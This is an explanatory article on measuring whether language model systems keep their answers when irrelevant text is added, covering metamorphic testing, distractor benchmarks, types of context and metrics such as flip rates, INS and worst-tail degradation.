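# Invariance to irrelevant context as a robustness metric for deployed language model systems

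## What does it mean for an answer to be invariant to irrelevant context?

A language model system is invariant to irrelevant context if its answer to a question stays the same when the input also includes text that has no bearing on the question. Developers can measure this by asking the same questions with and without such text and counting how often the answer changes.

A customer asks a shop's support assistant whether they can return a kettle after 20 days. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, and the assistant's instructions include this rule, so the answer is yes. The answer should still be yes if the assistant's input also contains the product page for a folding chair, because nothing on that page concerns kettles or returns. If adding the page changes the answer to no, the customer loses a refund they were entitled to.

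The *clean input* is the customer's question with nothing added. The chair page is *irrelevant context*, meaning added text that should change neither the correct answer nor what the customer is asking for. A tester runs the system with and without the added text, keeping the question, the correct answer and all the settings the same. The answer is invariant if its substance stays the same, so "Yes, you have 30 days" and "You can still send it back" count as one answer. The *invariance rate*, measured over many such pairs of runs, is the share in which the answer stays the same.

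A tester also has to decide whether to test the *model*, meaning the language model alone, or the *system*, meaning the whole product the customer uses. The system includes the model and its instructions, retrieval (the search step that fetches documents), tools, memory, filters and settings. It can be more or less robust than the model alone. The chair page does no harm if the retrieval step leaves it out before the model runs. But leftover text can get into the search query and bring back the wrong documents, and then even a very robust model has to work from them.

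Researchers have mostly tested models rather than whole systems, pasting in the extra text by hand. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing systems by running 15 models as agents, meaning programs that act through tools, on web research and simulated customer service. For each set of tasks they used a single scaffold, the code that offers a model tools and carries out its requests, and they warn that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results. A developer therefore can't assume that a product has the same invariance rate as the model it uses.

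### Accuracy, consistency and rewording

An assistant that answers no to every question about returns is perfectly invariant, but its answer about the kettle is wrong, because invariance only measures whether answers stay the same when irrelevant context changes. Accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change, so a level score does not establish invariance. Suppose the assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right on clean inputs. When the chair page is added, six right answers turn wrong and six wrong answers turn right. Accuracy is still 80%, but at least twelve answers have changed. A change between right and wrong is a *flip*, and the six changes from right to wrong are harmful flips. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found this pattern in recent models. The models' overall scores usually barely moved, while some questions became much harder for them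 and others easier.

Consistency is the degree to which an assistant produces the same outcome when given an identical input again. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the assistant may answer the same request differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored agents on a scale where 0 means success half the time and 1 means the same outcome every time. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, so this measure too is separate from accuracy. Outcomes varied even though they set the randomness to zero wherever a model allowed it. Rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server can be enough to change an answer.

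Inconsistency can easily be mistaken for a failure of invariance. If the assistant answers yes in 80% of runs whatever else is in its input, two runs will give different answers 32% of the time. A tester who compares one clean run with one run that includes the chair page will therefore often wrongly conclude that the page changed the answer. For a system whose answers vary, invariance has to mean that the *probability* of each answer stays the same, and estimating a probability takes repeated runs.

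A test of stability under rewording changes the words of the question itself. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" where another would write "cancel my subscription". A test with irrelevant context keeps the question's wording and adds other text. Doing well on one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of doing well on another. Most of the agents they tested coped well with tool failures and rearranged data formats, but the agents differed widely in how they handled paraphrased instructions. The study's score for rewording divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals, so flips in opposite directions cancel out, as they did in the 100 questions above.

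### A test that needs no answer key

A tester can see that an answer has changed without knowing which answer is right. Software engineers call this a metamorphic test. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose output is hard to verify. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. If the network is large, nobody can tell by looking whether the path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. So the tester swaps the two points and runs the program again. If the distances differ, the program has an error.

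The idea suits language models because many questions people ask them have several acceptable answers, and writing an answer key is slow and expensive. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the two fields. In this literature, the kettle question alone is called the source input, and the kettle question with the chair page is called the follow-up input. "The answer stays the same" is the metamorphic relation, a condition that must hold if the system works correctly. The shop could take ten thousand real questions from its logs, add a random product page to each and count the changed answers, without anyone deciding what the right answers were.

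A system can pass such a test by giving the same wrong answer both times. If the answers differ and only one answer can be right, at least one of them is wrong, but the test does not show which. Telling whether the irrelevant context made the answer wrong or corrected it therefore still requires an answer key.

A failed test can also be a false alarm, and the best evidence on how often this happens comes from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026). The tool it describes applies 36 metamorphic relations, one of which adds a random sentence to the input. In 561,267 test runs on three older models, including GPT-4, an average of 18% failed. The researchers examined 937 failures by hand and found that between 0% and 70% were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether two free-text answers are the same. By default, the tool treats them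 as equivalent if their similarity score is at least 0.8, and two answers that differ only in saying yes or no may well reach that score. Changed answers therefore need to be checked by hand before they are counted as faults.

### From one distracting sentence to long contexts

Experiments with added text predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested models that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They added one sentence to the end of a paragraph without changing the question or its correct answer. Asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading model correctly answered John Elway. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered Jeff Dean.

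Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. That is close to a worst case, because the procedure tried up to five sentences for each question and kept the most damaging one. A randomly chosen sentence did less harm. It lowered the score of the model in the Super Bowl example from 80.0 to 46.9, while the most damaging sentence lowered it to 34.2. Human readers' scores fell by only 3.4 points with a random sentence, which supports the claim that the added sentences were irrelevant.

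*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned experiments of this sort into a standard procedure called CheckList. It borrows from metamorphic testing and includes an *invariance test*, which alters an input in a way that should not affect the prediction and counts how often the prediction changes. The alterations are general, not tailored to a particular model. The researchers added random web links and user names to tweets about airlines and had commercial services classify each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. One service's classification changed for 24.8% of the tweets. On a reading task, adding an irrelevant sentence made a question-answering model fail the test 9.8% of the time. A model that ignored all added text would do perfectly on invariance tests like these, so CheckList also includes tests in which the added text *should* matter. For example, adding "You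 are lame" to the end of a tweet to an airline must not make the classification more positive.

GSM-IC, introduced by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, is the benchmark that made irrelevant context a standard topic for large language models. It starts from 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, each of which at least one of the prompting methods under study could solve. The researchers added one sentence from a template to each problem and varied the sentence's topic, its characters and the size of its numbers. They checked by hand that the solutions stayed the same, and ended up with 58,052 problems. In one of them, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24, with or without the added sentence about how the age of Claire's father once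 compared with Jessica's.

On a sample of 4,000 of these problems, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, got 72.4% right, down from 95.0% on the clean versions. It solved only 6% of the 100 original problems under *every* added sentence, and the best of the basic prompting methods reached 18%. The 6% depends heavily on how many sentences the researchers tried, unlike the 72.4%. The sample has about forty sentences per problem, and a model with an independent 95% chance on each would get all forty right for only about 13% of problems. The clean score probably overstates the model's accuracy a little, since the benchmark includes only problems that some method had already solved.

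Later models do far better on such problems. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, keep high accuracy on GSM-IC. Testers no longer learn much from adding one stray sentence to an easy sum, and researchers have moved on to larger and odder additions. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built arithmetic problems with up to fifteen distractors and found that accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose. Gema and colleagues got some reasoning models to miscount an apple and an orange by adding irrelevant probabilities to the question. Zhang and colleagues used the longest additions, putting about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of invented words or random web pages before an ordinary exam question.

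### Where deployed systems meet irrelevant text

Inputs that long and untidy are normal in deployed products, and the clean input hardly ever occurs in the shop. The search step fetches five passages for the kettle question, and perhaps one of them states the return rule. The order lookup tool returns the whole record, including warehouse codes. The customer asked about a lamp ten minutes earlier, and that exchange is still in the input. If the assistant has a memory, the input may also include a note from last month about the customer's delivery preferences.

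Other products also have to handle irrelevant context. Zhang and colleagues describe coding agents that read long source files and logs before making a small edit, and research agents that work from noisy search results. Gema and colleagues note that users also supply more background than the question needs.

*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chat history changes a model's answers. It places a benchmark question, with its wording unchanged, at the end of a simulated conversation whose earlier turns reveal details such as the user's first language or insurance status. The models' answers flipped in both directions. Some of these details could be relevant to some questions. A patient's insurance status doesn't affect what a symptom means, but it may well affect where the patient should go for treatment.

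A shift in an answer matters more when the system is an agent, because the agent acts on its answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a shift at a single step may trigger something irreversible or carry over into later steps. A support assistant that can issue refunds might look up the order, check the policy, calculate the amount and then pay. The output of each step usually stays in the input for the next, so by the time the assistant decides on the refund, most of its input may have nothing to do with the kettle.

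## What counts as irrelevant?

An invariance rate depends on someone's judgement, before running any model, that the added text should not change the answer. Suppose a tester draws random product pages for the kettle question, and one happens to describe the same kettle, marked "clearance, no returns". The assistant correctly changes its answer to no, but the test counts this as a failure because the tester had labelled the page irrelevant. If the assistant overlooks the notice and still says yes, it passes.

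The word "irrelevant" is loose. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists four sentences that could come before the prompt "Greece is located on the continent of", which a model has to complete: "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia", "Greece is in Asia" and "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". None of them contains the information needed, so all four are irrelevant in the usual sense. But the one about Greece gives a wrong answer, and the one about Japan shows that the answer should be a continent.

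### Five kinds of context

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use a finer division, which they describe as standard in research on retrieval and distraction. Their running example is a model completing "The capital of Germany is".

| Kind | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | The correct answer |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | A competing answer to the same question |
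| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | An example of the same kind of question, answered |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | A coherent statement about something else |
| Random | "Calculator." | An arbitrary word |

The "irrelevant" class is narrower than irrelevant context in general, since the sentence about Paris doesn't change the capital of Germany either. Only the last two classes give a clean test of invariance. A system that did not know the capital *should* change its answer after reading the golden sentence. Its instructions determine whether it should follow the counterfactual one. A shop may well tell its assistant to trust the shop's documents over what the model learned in training, and that assistant is following instructions when it switches to Munich.

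Related context is harder to classify because it can clarify the question without changing the correct answer. Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the words "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top completions included "love" and "football". When they first added a sentence stating that the primary language of Russia is Russian, the top completions shifted to Spanish. A tester who counted this change as a failure would penalise the model for using a fair hint. "Computers are useful" and "Calculator" give a system no good reason to change its answer, because they contain no evidence, rival answer or hint.

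The boundaries are not sharp. Kukreja and colleagues define the irrelevant class as text that shares no entity, relation or topic with the question. But when they varied the distance between text and question, their nearest "irrelevant" sentences stated a different fact about the same country, which their own definition would place in another class.

### From invented words to stray facts

The most controlled irrelevant material is meaningless text. Zhang and colleagues generated random strings of three to eight lowercase letters and removed any that were too common in English. They then joined randomly chosen strings with spaces to make ten texts of about 21,000 characters each. They call this the cleanest way to isolate the effect because the strings look like words but contain no facts that could bear on a question, though the shop's assistant will never receive anything like them.

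Random tokens are slightly closer to language. Zhang and colleagues sampled them from a model's vocabulary, so the text contains real words and pieces of words in random order. A real word can be related to the question by chance.

Random web pages are real writing, so they are more likely than nonsense to be related to a question by chance. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages selected for educational value. They warn of this risk and use the pages only to check that the effect is not limited to nonsense. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) instead drew random documents from a question-answering collection for NoisyBench, a benchmark built from eleven existing datasets.

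Unrelated chat history is closer to what a deployed assistant has in its input. Lee and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues had the model answer twenty other questions from the same exam before the test question. Those earlier questions are unrelated in content, but they share the test question's format and sometimes its subject, so they are less clearly irrelevant than a conversation from WildChat. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this kind of history affected answers more than any other kind of text, and they suspect the shared format is the reason.

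The position of added text can matter as much as its content. Lee and colleagues put their added text before the question. When they instead put a chat history after the question, models tended to answer only the last message, and scores fell the most. This drop is hardly a failure of invariance, because a chat that continues after the question changes what the user appears to be asking for, even if the later messages are entirely about something else.

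The last method puts unrelated facts inside the problem, as in the sum about Jessica's age. This is close to how people write, since users often include irrelevant details. Yang and colleagues built their arithmetic problems from a graph in which points are quantities and arrows show which quantities are needed to calculate others. The solution is a path through the graph, and every point off that path becomes a distractor, a quantity that the problem mentions but the solution never uses. GSM-Plus, a benchmark summarised in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), adds sentences that are on the problem's topic but not needed for the solution.

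Text can therefore be more natural without being less certain to be irrelevant. A stray fact in an arithmetic problem is much more natural than a page of invented words, and we can prove from the graph that it is irrelevant. Nobody has such a proof for a random web page.

### Hard negatives test the choice of evidence

A *hard negative* is a text that looks relevant to the question but does not support the correct answer. For example, the shop's search step might return the rule for refrigerators, which customers have to send back within 14 days. If the assistant applies that rule to the kettle, it wrongly refuses the refund. This error is serious, but it differs from being misled by a page about a chair. The assistant was right to consult a returns rule but picked the wrong one. To answer correctly, it has to weigh two pieces of apparent evidence, whereas it only has to ignore the chair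 page. Jia and Liang's sentence about Jeff Dean and "Champ Bowl XXXIV" was also a hard negative.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, describe four ways to write such passages:

- A related-topic passage discusses something close to the question. Asked when Abraham Lincoln was born, the model reads about the birth of his son Robert in 1843.
- A hypothetical passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different.
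- A negated passage mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it, for example by calling it a common misconception.
- A modal passage offers a wrong answer as a mere possibility, such as a way in which the Pyramids "may have been built".

They also measure something other than invariance. They tell the model to answer from the passage, or to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain an answer. The distracting effect of a passage *p* on a question *q* is then

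DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*),

the probability that the model fails to abstain. There is no clean run to compare with. A model that ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory gets a high score, although the passage did nothing to its answer. Amiraz and colleagues know this, and use the score only to rank passages for the same question.

Their results fit the view that hard negatives are a separate problem. A passage's distracting effect correlated strongly across models, so part of the difficulty lies in the passage. Zhang and colleagues, who used invented words, found that the questions that changed for one model had almost no correlation with those that changed for another. The two studies correlate different quantities, but this contrast would be surprising if both tests measured the same weakness.

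An invariance test that excludes hard negatives misses much of the irrelevant text that reaches a product with a search step. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a search engine ranks highest are also the most distracting, and that adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the top few even more distracting. A developer needs one test with hard negatives and one without, scored separately.

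### Checks that keep a text irrelevant

The simplest check looks for shared words. Kukreja and colleagues rejected any Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, the subject of the question, or any other subject or answer of the same type. For the German question, this rules out Germany, Berlin, and other countries and their capitals. They also rejected paragraphs containing a word too similar in meaning to the answer, defined as a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the two words' vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meanings).

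A word filter can still miss a relevant passage. "Small electricals bought in the January sale are exempt" shares no word with "Can I return my kettle after 20 days?", but it could reverse the answer. Amiraz and colleagues therefore added a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They treated a passage as relevant if it contained the correct answer or if the statement "the answer to this question is X" followed from it. This catches paraphrases of the correct answer but misses passages that make a different answer correct.

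Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro review the hard negatives it had written. Given the question, the correct answer and the new text, the model checked whether the text altered the question and, if not, whether it contained or implied the answer. These checks removed 2.7% of the examples and left 2,766. They found nothing to remove in a similar inspection of the random documents and chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models under test, so a connection it tends to miss could have survived the review and then affected its own score.

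All three checks use the correct answer, which removes some of the appeal of metamorphic testing, since it was meant to work without an answer key. A team with ten thousand logged questions and no answer key can compare the words in each question with those on the page, or have people read a sample.

It is worth reading a sample of the failures, because some are false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the full study behind the LLMORPH tool, reports that 62% of the failures checked by hand were real faults and 38% were false alarms. The researchers checked three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, so common and rare failures count equally, and the share of false alarms among all failures could be quite different. They also collected false-alarm rates from earlier studies of other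 language software, which ranged from 0% to 57%.

The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty input. One relation misspells a word and expects the same answer, but it changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related could answer "son" or "successor", and the test treated these two good answers as a contradiction. Most of the 36 relations rewrite the input, which is more likely to produce a faulty input than adding a sentence to the end, so 38% is probably too high for a test with irrelevant context. The relation that adds a random sentence had a failure rate of 11%, well below the average for all 36. Cho and colleagues did not run it on sentiment analysis, where the added sentence may express its own sentiment.

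Repeating the test does not filter out bad inputs. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test nine more times. Among the failures they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults failed all ten times, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty input. A text that changes the question will reliably change the answer, so a tester who trusts only the most repeatable failures may end up with a higher proportion of false alarms. Checking only failures also misses the cases in which the answer should have changed but stayed the same.

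### Readers assume that what they are told matters

A deeper objection to testing for invariance comes from pragmatics, the study of how people understand more than the words alone convey. Listeners generally assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. Suppose a customer writes, "I bought a folding chair from you last month. Can I return my kettle after 20 days?" A good shop worker might ask whether the two were part of one offer. Language models learn from human writing, in which an extra sentence usually has a point. If the assistant also asks about the chair, the extra sentence has changed its reply for a sensible reason.

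The strength of this objection depends on who added the text. A customer who mentions a chair may mean something by it, but nobody means anything by a page about a chair that the search step inserts. The model can only take account of this difference if the system marks where the text came from. Zhang and colleagues put their invented words in an extra user message, so the words were labeled as coming from the user.

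Even so, the objection explains little of what they found. A reader could probably infer little from 21,000 characters of nonsense. If the added text worked by changing how models read unclear questions, results on those questions should have changed most. Zhang and colleagues had three models flag ambiguous or underspecified questions, and found that ambiguity was unrelated to the size or direction of the change. They also looked at questions on which gpt-5.4 had become much worse. On one set of exam questions, 62% of the new errors were calculation mistakes, which no assumption about what the user meant would justify.

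The objection has more force against *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 360 sentences, each about two people and missing one pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash." The model has to choose "he" or "she" for the customer, whose gender is unknown. The researchers tested each sentence alone and after a sentence about the other person, such as "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair." Here "she" is the technician, so the added sentence doesn't indicate the customer's gender. They also tried "he" in the added sentence, and two unrelated sentences, "The sky is blue" and "North is south".

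The technician's pronoun shifted the choice in all five of the models they tested, which were open models with at most 22 billion parameters. In most of them it predicted the answer better than stereotypes about the role or any other feature they examined. Kumar and colleagues then asked whether the dependence could be reduced to a simple shift in how often a model chooses each pronoun. They took pairs of sentences about the same two people and put them in both orders, *a* and *b*. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the pronouns in the two sentences, with +1 for "she" and −1 for "he", and let angle brackets mean an average. The dependence is irreducible if this quantity is above zero:

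ΔC = |⟨*X*₁*X*₂⟩ₐ − ⟨*X*₁*X*₂⟩ᵦ| − (|⟨*X*₁⟩ₐ − ⟨*X*₁⟩ᵦ| + |⟨*X*₂⟩ₐ − ⟨*X*₂⟩ᵦ|)

The first part measures how much the agreement between the two pronouns depends on the order. The part in brackets measures how much each pronoun's own frequency depends on it. Suppose the added sentence contains "she" half the time. If a model always repeats the pronoun, agreement is 1 in both orders, so ΔC is 0. If a model repeats the pronoun in one order and picks the opposite in the other, agreement goes from 1 to −1 while each pronoun is still "she" half the time, so ΔC is 2.

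Across the five models, between 19% and 52% of the 180 pairs showed irreducible dependence. These percentages don't measure how often invariance fails, since a model that always repeats the pronoun would violate invariance every time and still score 0%. The results also depend on prompt details. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of pairs showed this dependence when the prompt offered the masculine pronoun first, but only 3% did when it offered the feminine one first.

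The added sentences may not be uninformative. They concern the same two people in nearly the same words, which makes them related context in the five-way division. They are uninformative only if the reader correctly identifies which person each pronoun refers to, and the models often failed to do this. When asked which of the two people the blank referred to, they were right between 45% and 74% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. If a model has just read that the technician is "she" and wrongly takes the blank to mean the technician, "she" is the right pronoun under that reading, and the mistake is in identifying the person.

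Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no human baseline. People might also lean towards one pronoun, perhaps choosing a different one for the second person mentioned to keep the two apart. The customer's gender is unknown, so the added sentence can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. "They" would have been a natural answer, but the researchers excluded it because it presupposes nothing about gender and so isn't equivalent to the other two. The unrelated sentences are a cleaner test, and they shifted the answers less in every model but one.

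### Letting the task decide

A tester can answer the objection by using the task's specification to state in advance what the answer may depend on. Yang and colleagues' graph is the strictest example. The answer does not depend on an extra quantity, even if a reader suspects it was included for a reason. The shop's returns policy can also serve as a specification if it makes refunds depend only on the item, its condition and the date of purchase. A folding chair then has no bearing on the kettle's refund, even if the customer brings it up. The assistant may still mention the chair politely, as long as the decision stays the same.

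A specification also settles many borderline cases question by question. For a medical assistant, it can list the questions on which a patient's insurance status may affect the answer. The specification has to be written before the test, because a tester who has already seen the failures can raise the invariance rate to almost any level by reclassifying texts as relevant.

Many requests have no such specification. If a customer asks the assistant to suggest a present for a friend, sensible people could disagree about whether an earlier remark about camping matters. A tester can leave such requests out, but then the rate covers only the part of the product's work that has clear rules. Or the tester can have several people judge each pair beforehand and keep only the pairs they agree on. Different rules will give different rates for the same system, so the tester has to publish the rule with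 the rate.

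## Which number should be reported?

Two testers who agree on which texts are irrelevant can still report very different scores for the same answers. Suppose the shop asks its assistant ten questions about returns, and its policy allows only one correct decision for each: refund, exchange or refuse. The assistant answers each question once on the clean input and once with the chair page added. For simplicity, assume it would give the same answers if the shop repeated the test.

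| Questions | Clean answer | Answer with the chair page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right |
| 6 and 7 | Right | Wrong |
| 8 and 9 | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong, but a different decision |

The assistant gets seven questions right both with and without the chair page, so the page has no effect on accuracy, even though it changes half the answers.

### Accuracy with and without the added text

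Let *N* be the number of questions. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the clean answer to question *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c*ᵢ′ be the same for the answer with the added text. The change in accuracy is

ΔAcc = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ′ − *c*ᵢ),

where Σ means the sum over all questions. In the example it is 0. The accuracy ratio is

*R* = Σ *c*ᵢ′ / Σ *c*ᵢ,

which is 7/7, or 1.

The ratio helps when comparing systems that have different success rates before any disturbance. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate websites and phone apps, and disturbed them with pop-ups, delays and misleading buttons. One agent's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and another's from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both lost about 14 points, but the ratios are 0.83 and 0.57 because the weaker agent lost a much larger share of its original success rate. Shi and colleagues call this ratio normalized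 accuracy, and it is 0.76 for code-davinci-002 on their arithmetic problems.

Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so an agent that improves under a disturbance gets the same score as one that doesn't change. The cap also lowers averages, so two tests with ratios of 1.1 and 0.9 average 0.95 instead of 1.

Both numbers miss changes that cancel, and cancellation is common. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed copies of themselves. Accuracy usually moved by two points or less, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Gains roughly matched losses, even though a random change has many ways to spoil a right answer and only one way to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that wrong answers change more easily because the model's margin, the gap in probability between its top two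 options, tends to be small when it is wrong. In one compressed model, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. The paper studied compression, but small margins would make wrong answers easier to change with added text too.

### Counting the answers that change

Let same(*a*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ′) be 1 if the two answers to question *i* agree in substance and 0 if they don't. The answer-level invariance rate is

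Inv = (1/*N*) Σ same(*a*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ′).

Only questions 1 to 5 keep their answers, so the rate is 50%. The flip rate counts changes between right and wrong:

*F* = (1/*N*) Σ |*c*ᵢ′ − *c*ᵢ|.

Questions 6 to 9 flip, so it is 40%. The missing 10% is question 10, where one wrong decision replaced another.

Dutta and colleagues don't count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip, because two models rarely produce the same wrong free-text answer word for word and counting every mismatch would inflate the number. They also suggest that users may care less about such changes. Including them would have raised the flip count by 43% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Whether users care depends on the product. For example, a customer owed a refund is worse off if the assistant refuses outright than if it offers an exchange, though both decisions are wrong.

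The harmful flip rate counts only losses:

*H* = (1/*N*) Σ *c*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ′).

This gives 2/10, or 20%. Dividing by the number of correct clean answers instead gives 2/7, or 29%. *Are You Sure?* (2023), a study of how models respond when users challenge their answers, uses this second denominator. The 20% is the share of all customers who lose a correct decision because of the page. The 29% is the risk to a customer whom the assistant would otherwise have served correctly, and it allows a fairer comparison between systems with different clean accuracy. If a paper reports "harmful flips" without the denominator, readers can't tell which rate it means.

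Flips are losses plus gains, and the change in accuracy is gains minus losses. A reader who has both can therefore calculate the losses:

*H* = (*F* − ΔAcc)/2.

Here that is (0.4 − 0)/2 = 0.2. The formula fails if *F* also includes changes from one wrong answer to another, and some papers define "flip rate" that way.

### A public-health study with similar change rates

The definition matters in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026). The paper tested four small models on 300 questions, 100 each from a biomedical research set, a medical exam and a collection of tweets about Covid vaccines. One test put a false health claim before the question, with a note that the evidence did not support the claim. The other replaced medical terms with everyday words.

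Neither rewording the question nor adding false claims tests the effect of irrelevant context. Rewording changes the question itself, and the false claims are often about the same subject as the question. For example, "natural immunity is always better" appears before a tweet when the model has to classify the tweet's attitude to vaccines. The study therefore doesn't estimate invariance to irrelevant context, but its numbers are useful for learning to read a change rate.

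With the false claims added, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points and GPT-4.1-nano's by 8. Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT-4.1-nano changed more right answers, while Qwen switched more often between wrong ones. That may be true, but these figures don't establish it, because the 19.5% counts every changed answer, whether it went from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. Qwen could have gone from right to wrong on 6% to 12.75% of all questions, and GPT-4.1-nano on 8% to 13.75%.

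Suppose both models went from right to wrong on 10% of questions. Qwen would then have gone from wrong to right on 4% and GPT-4.1-nano on 2%, which leaves 5.5% and 7.5% for switches between wrong answers. GPT-4.1-nano would have switched between wrong answers more often than Qwen, the opposite of the explanation. The difference in accuracy is about six questions in 300. Counting the changes in each direction would show which account is correct.

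### INS and WTD

Because answers can vary between runs, Zhang and colleagues work with probabilities. Let *s*ᵢ₀ be the probability of a correct answer to question *i* on the clean input, and *s*ᵢⱼ the probability with context *j*, out of *M* contexts. The average change for the question is

Δᵢ = (1/*M*) Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ − *s*ᵢ₀.

Instability, or INS, is the average size of this change, whatever its direction:

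INS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|.

Worst-tail degradation, or WTD, is the average loss among the worst-affected *K*% of questions. With *m* as that number of questions, rounded up,

WTD = −(1/*m*) × (the sum of the *m* lowest values of Δᵢ).

In the example, Δᵢ is −1 for questions 6 and 7, +1 for questions 8 and 9, and 0 for the rest. INS is 0.4, the same as the flip rate. The two are always equal when there is only one context and the answers never vary. WTD for the worst 20% is 1, because both questions in that group went from always right to always wrong. Question 10 doesn't affect INS or WTD.

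INS detects changes that a comparison of the most common answers would miss. If the chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 60%, the most common answer is still right, but INS records a change of 0.3. But INS treats gains and losses alike, so a system that irrelevant text mostly helps can have the same INS as one that it mostly harms.

WTD captures the harm, but its value depends on *K*. In the example it is 1 for the worst 20%, 0.67 for the worst 30% and 0.4 for the worst half. It would still be 1 for the worst 20% if the chair page had spoiled all seven right answers. WTD measures the harm to the worst-affected questions but gives little information about how many others are harmed.

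The effects of different contexts can still cancel within INS, because the formula averages over contexts before taking the absolute value. Suppose the assistant gets a question right in half of its clean runs, in every run with the chair page, and in no run with a lamp page. The average over the two pages is still one half, so Δᵢ is 0. Taking the absolute value separately for each page would detect this, but it would need far more runs per page, since random variation between runs also inflates absolute values.

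### One failure is enough

The strict rate counts a question only if its answer survives every context tried:

Strict = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Πⱼ same(*a*ᵢ, *a*ᵢⱼ),

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the answer with context *j*. The symbol Πⱼ multiplies the results for all the contexts, so one changed answer makes the question count as 0. With only the chair page, the strict rate is 50%, the same as the invariance rate.

Adding the lamp page to the test brings the total to 20 pairs. If it spoils one of the five right answers that survived the chair page and leaves the other nine clean answers unchanged, the invariance rate rises to 70%, INS falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and the strict rate falls to 40%. The invariance rate and INS make the assistant look more stable because they average over both pages, and the lamp page is milder than the chair page.

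Averages give little weight to rare failures. If one page in twenty always turns a right answer wrong, that question adds only 0.05 to the sum of changes used to compute INS, though the assistant will fail every customer who asks it with that page in the input. The strict rate counts the whole question as a failure. But the strict rate never rises and may fall as testers try more contexts, so two strict rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of contexts, drawn in the same way.

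Shi and colleagues use a version called macro accuracy, which requires the answer to be *right* under every added sentence. A wrong answer that never changes counts as a success under the strict rate but as a failure under macro accuracy.

### High and low accuracy limit the scores

Accuracy limits how many answers can change. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows this for models that answer the same multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. If a question has one correct answer and the model's choice changes, at least one of its choices must be wrong. The shop's assistant gave 20 answers, six of them wrong, so its answers to at most six of the ten questions could have changed. In general, the share of changed answers cannot exceed 2(1 − *A*), where *A* is the average of the two accuracies. A system that is 98% accurate on both sides can't change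 more than 4% of its answers.

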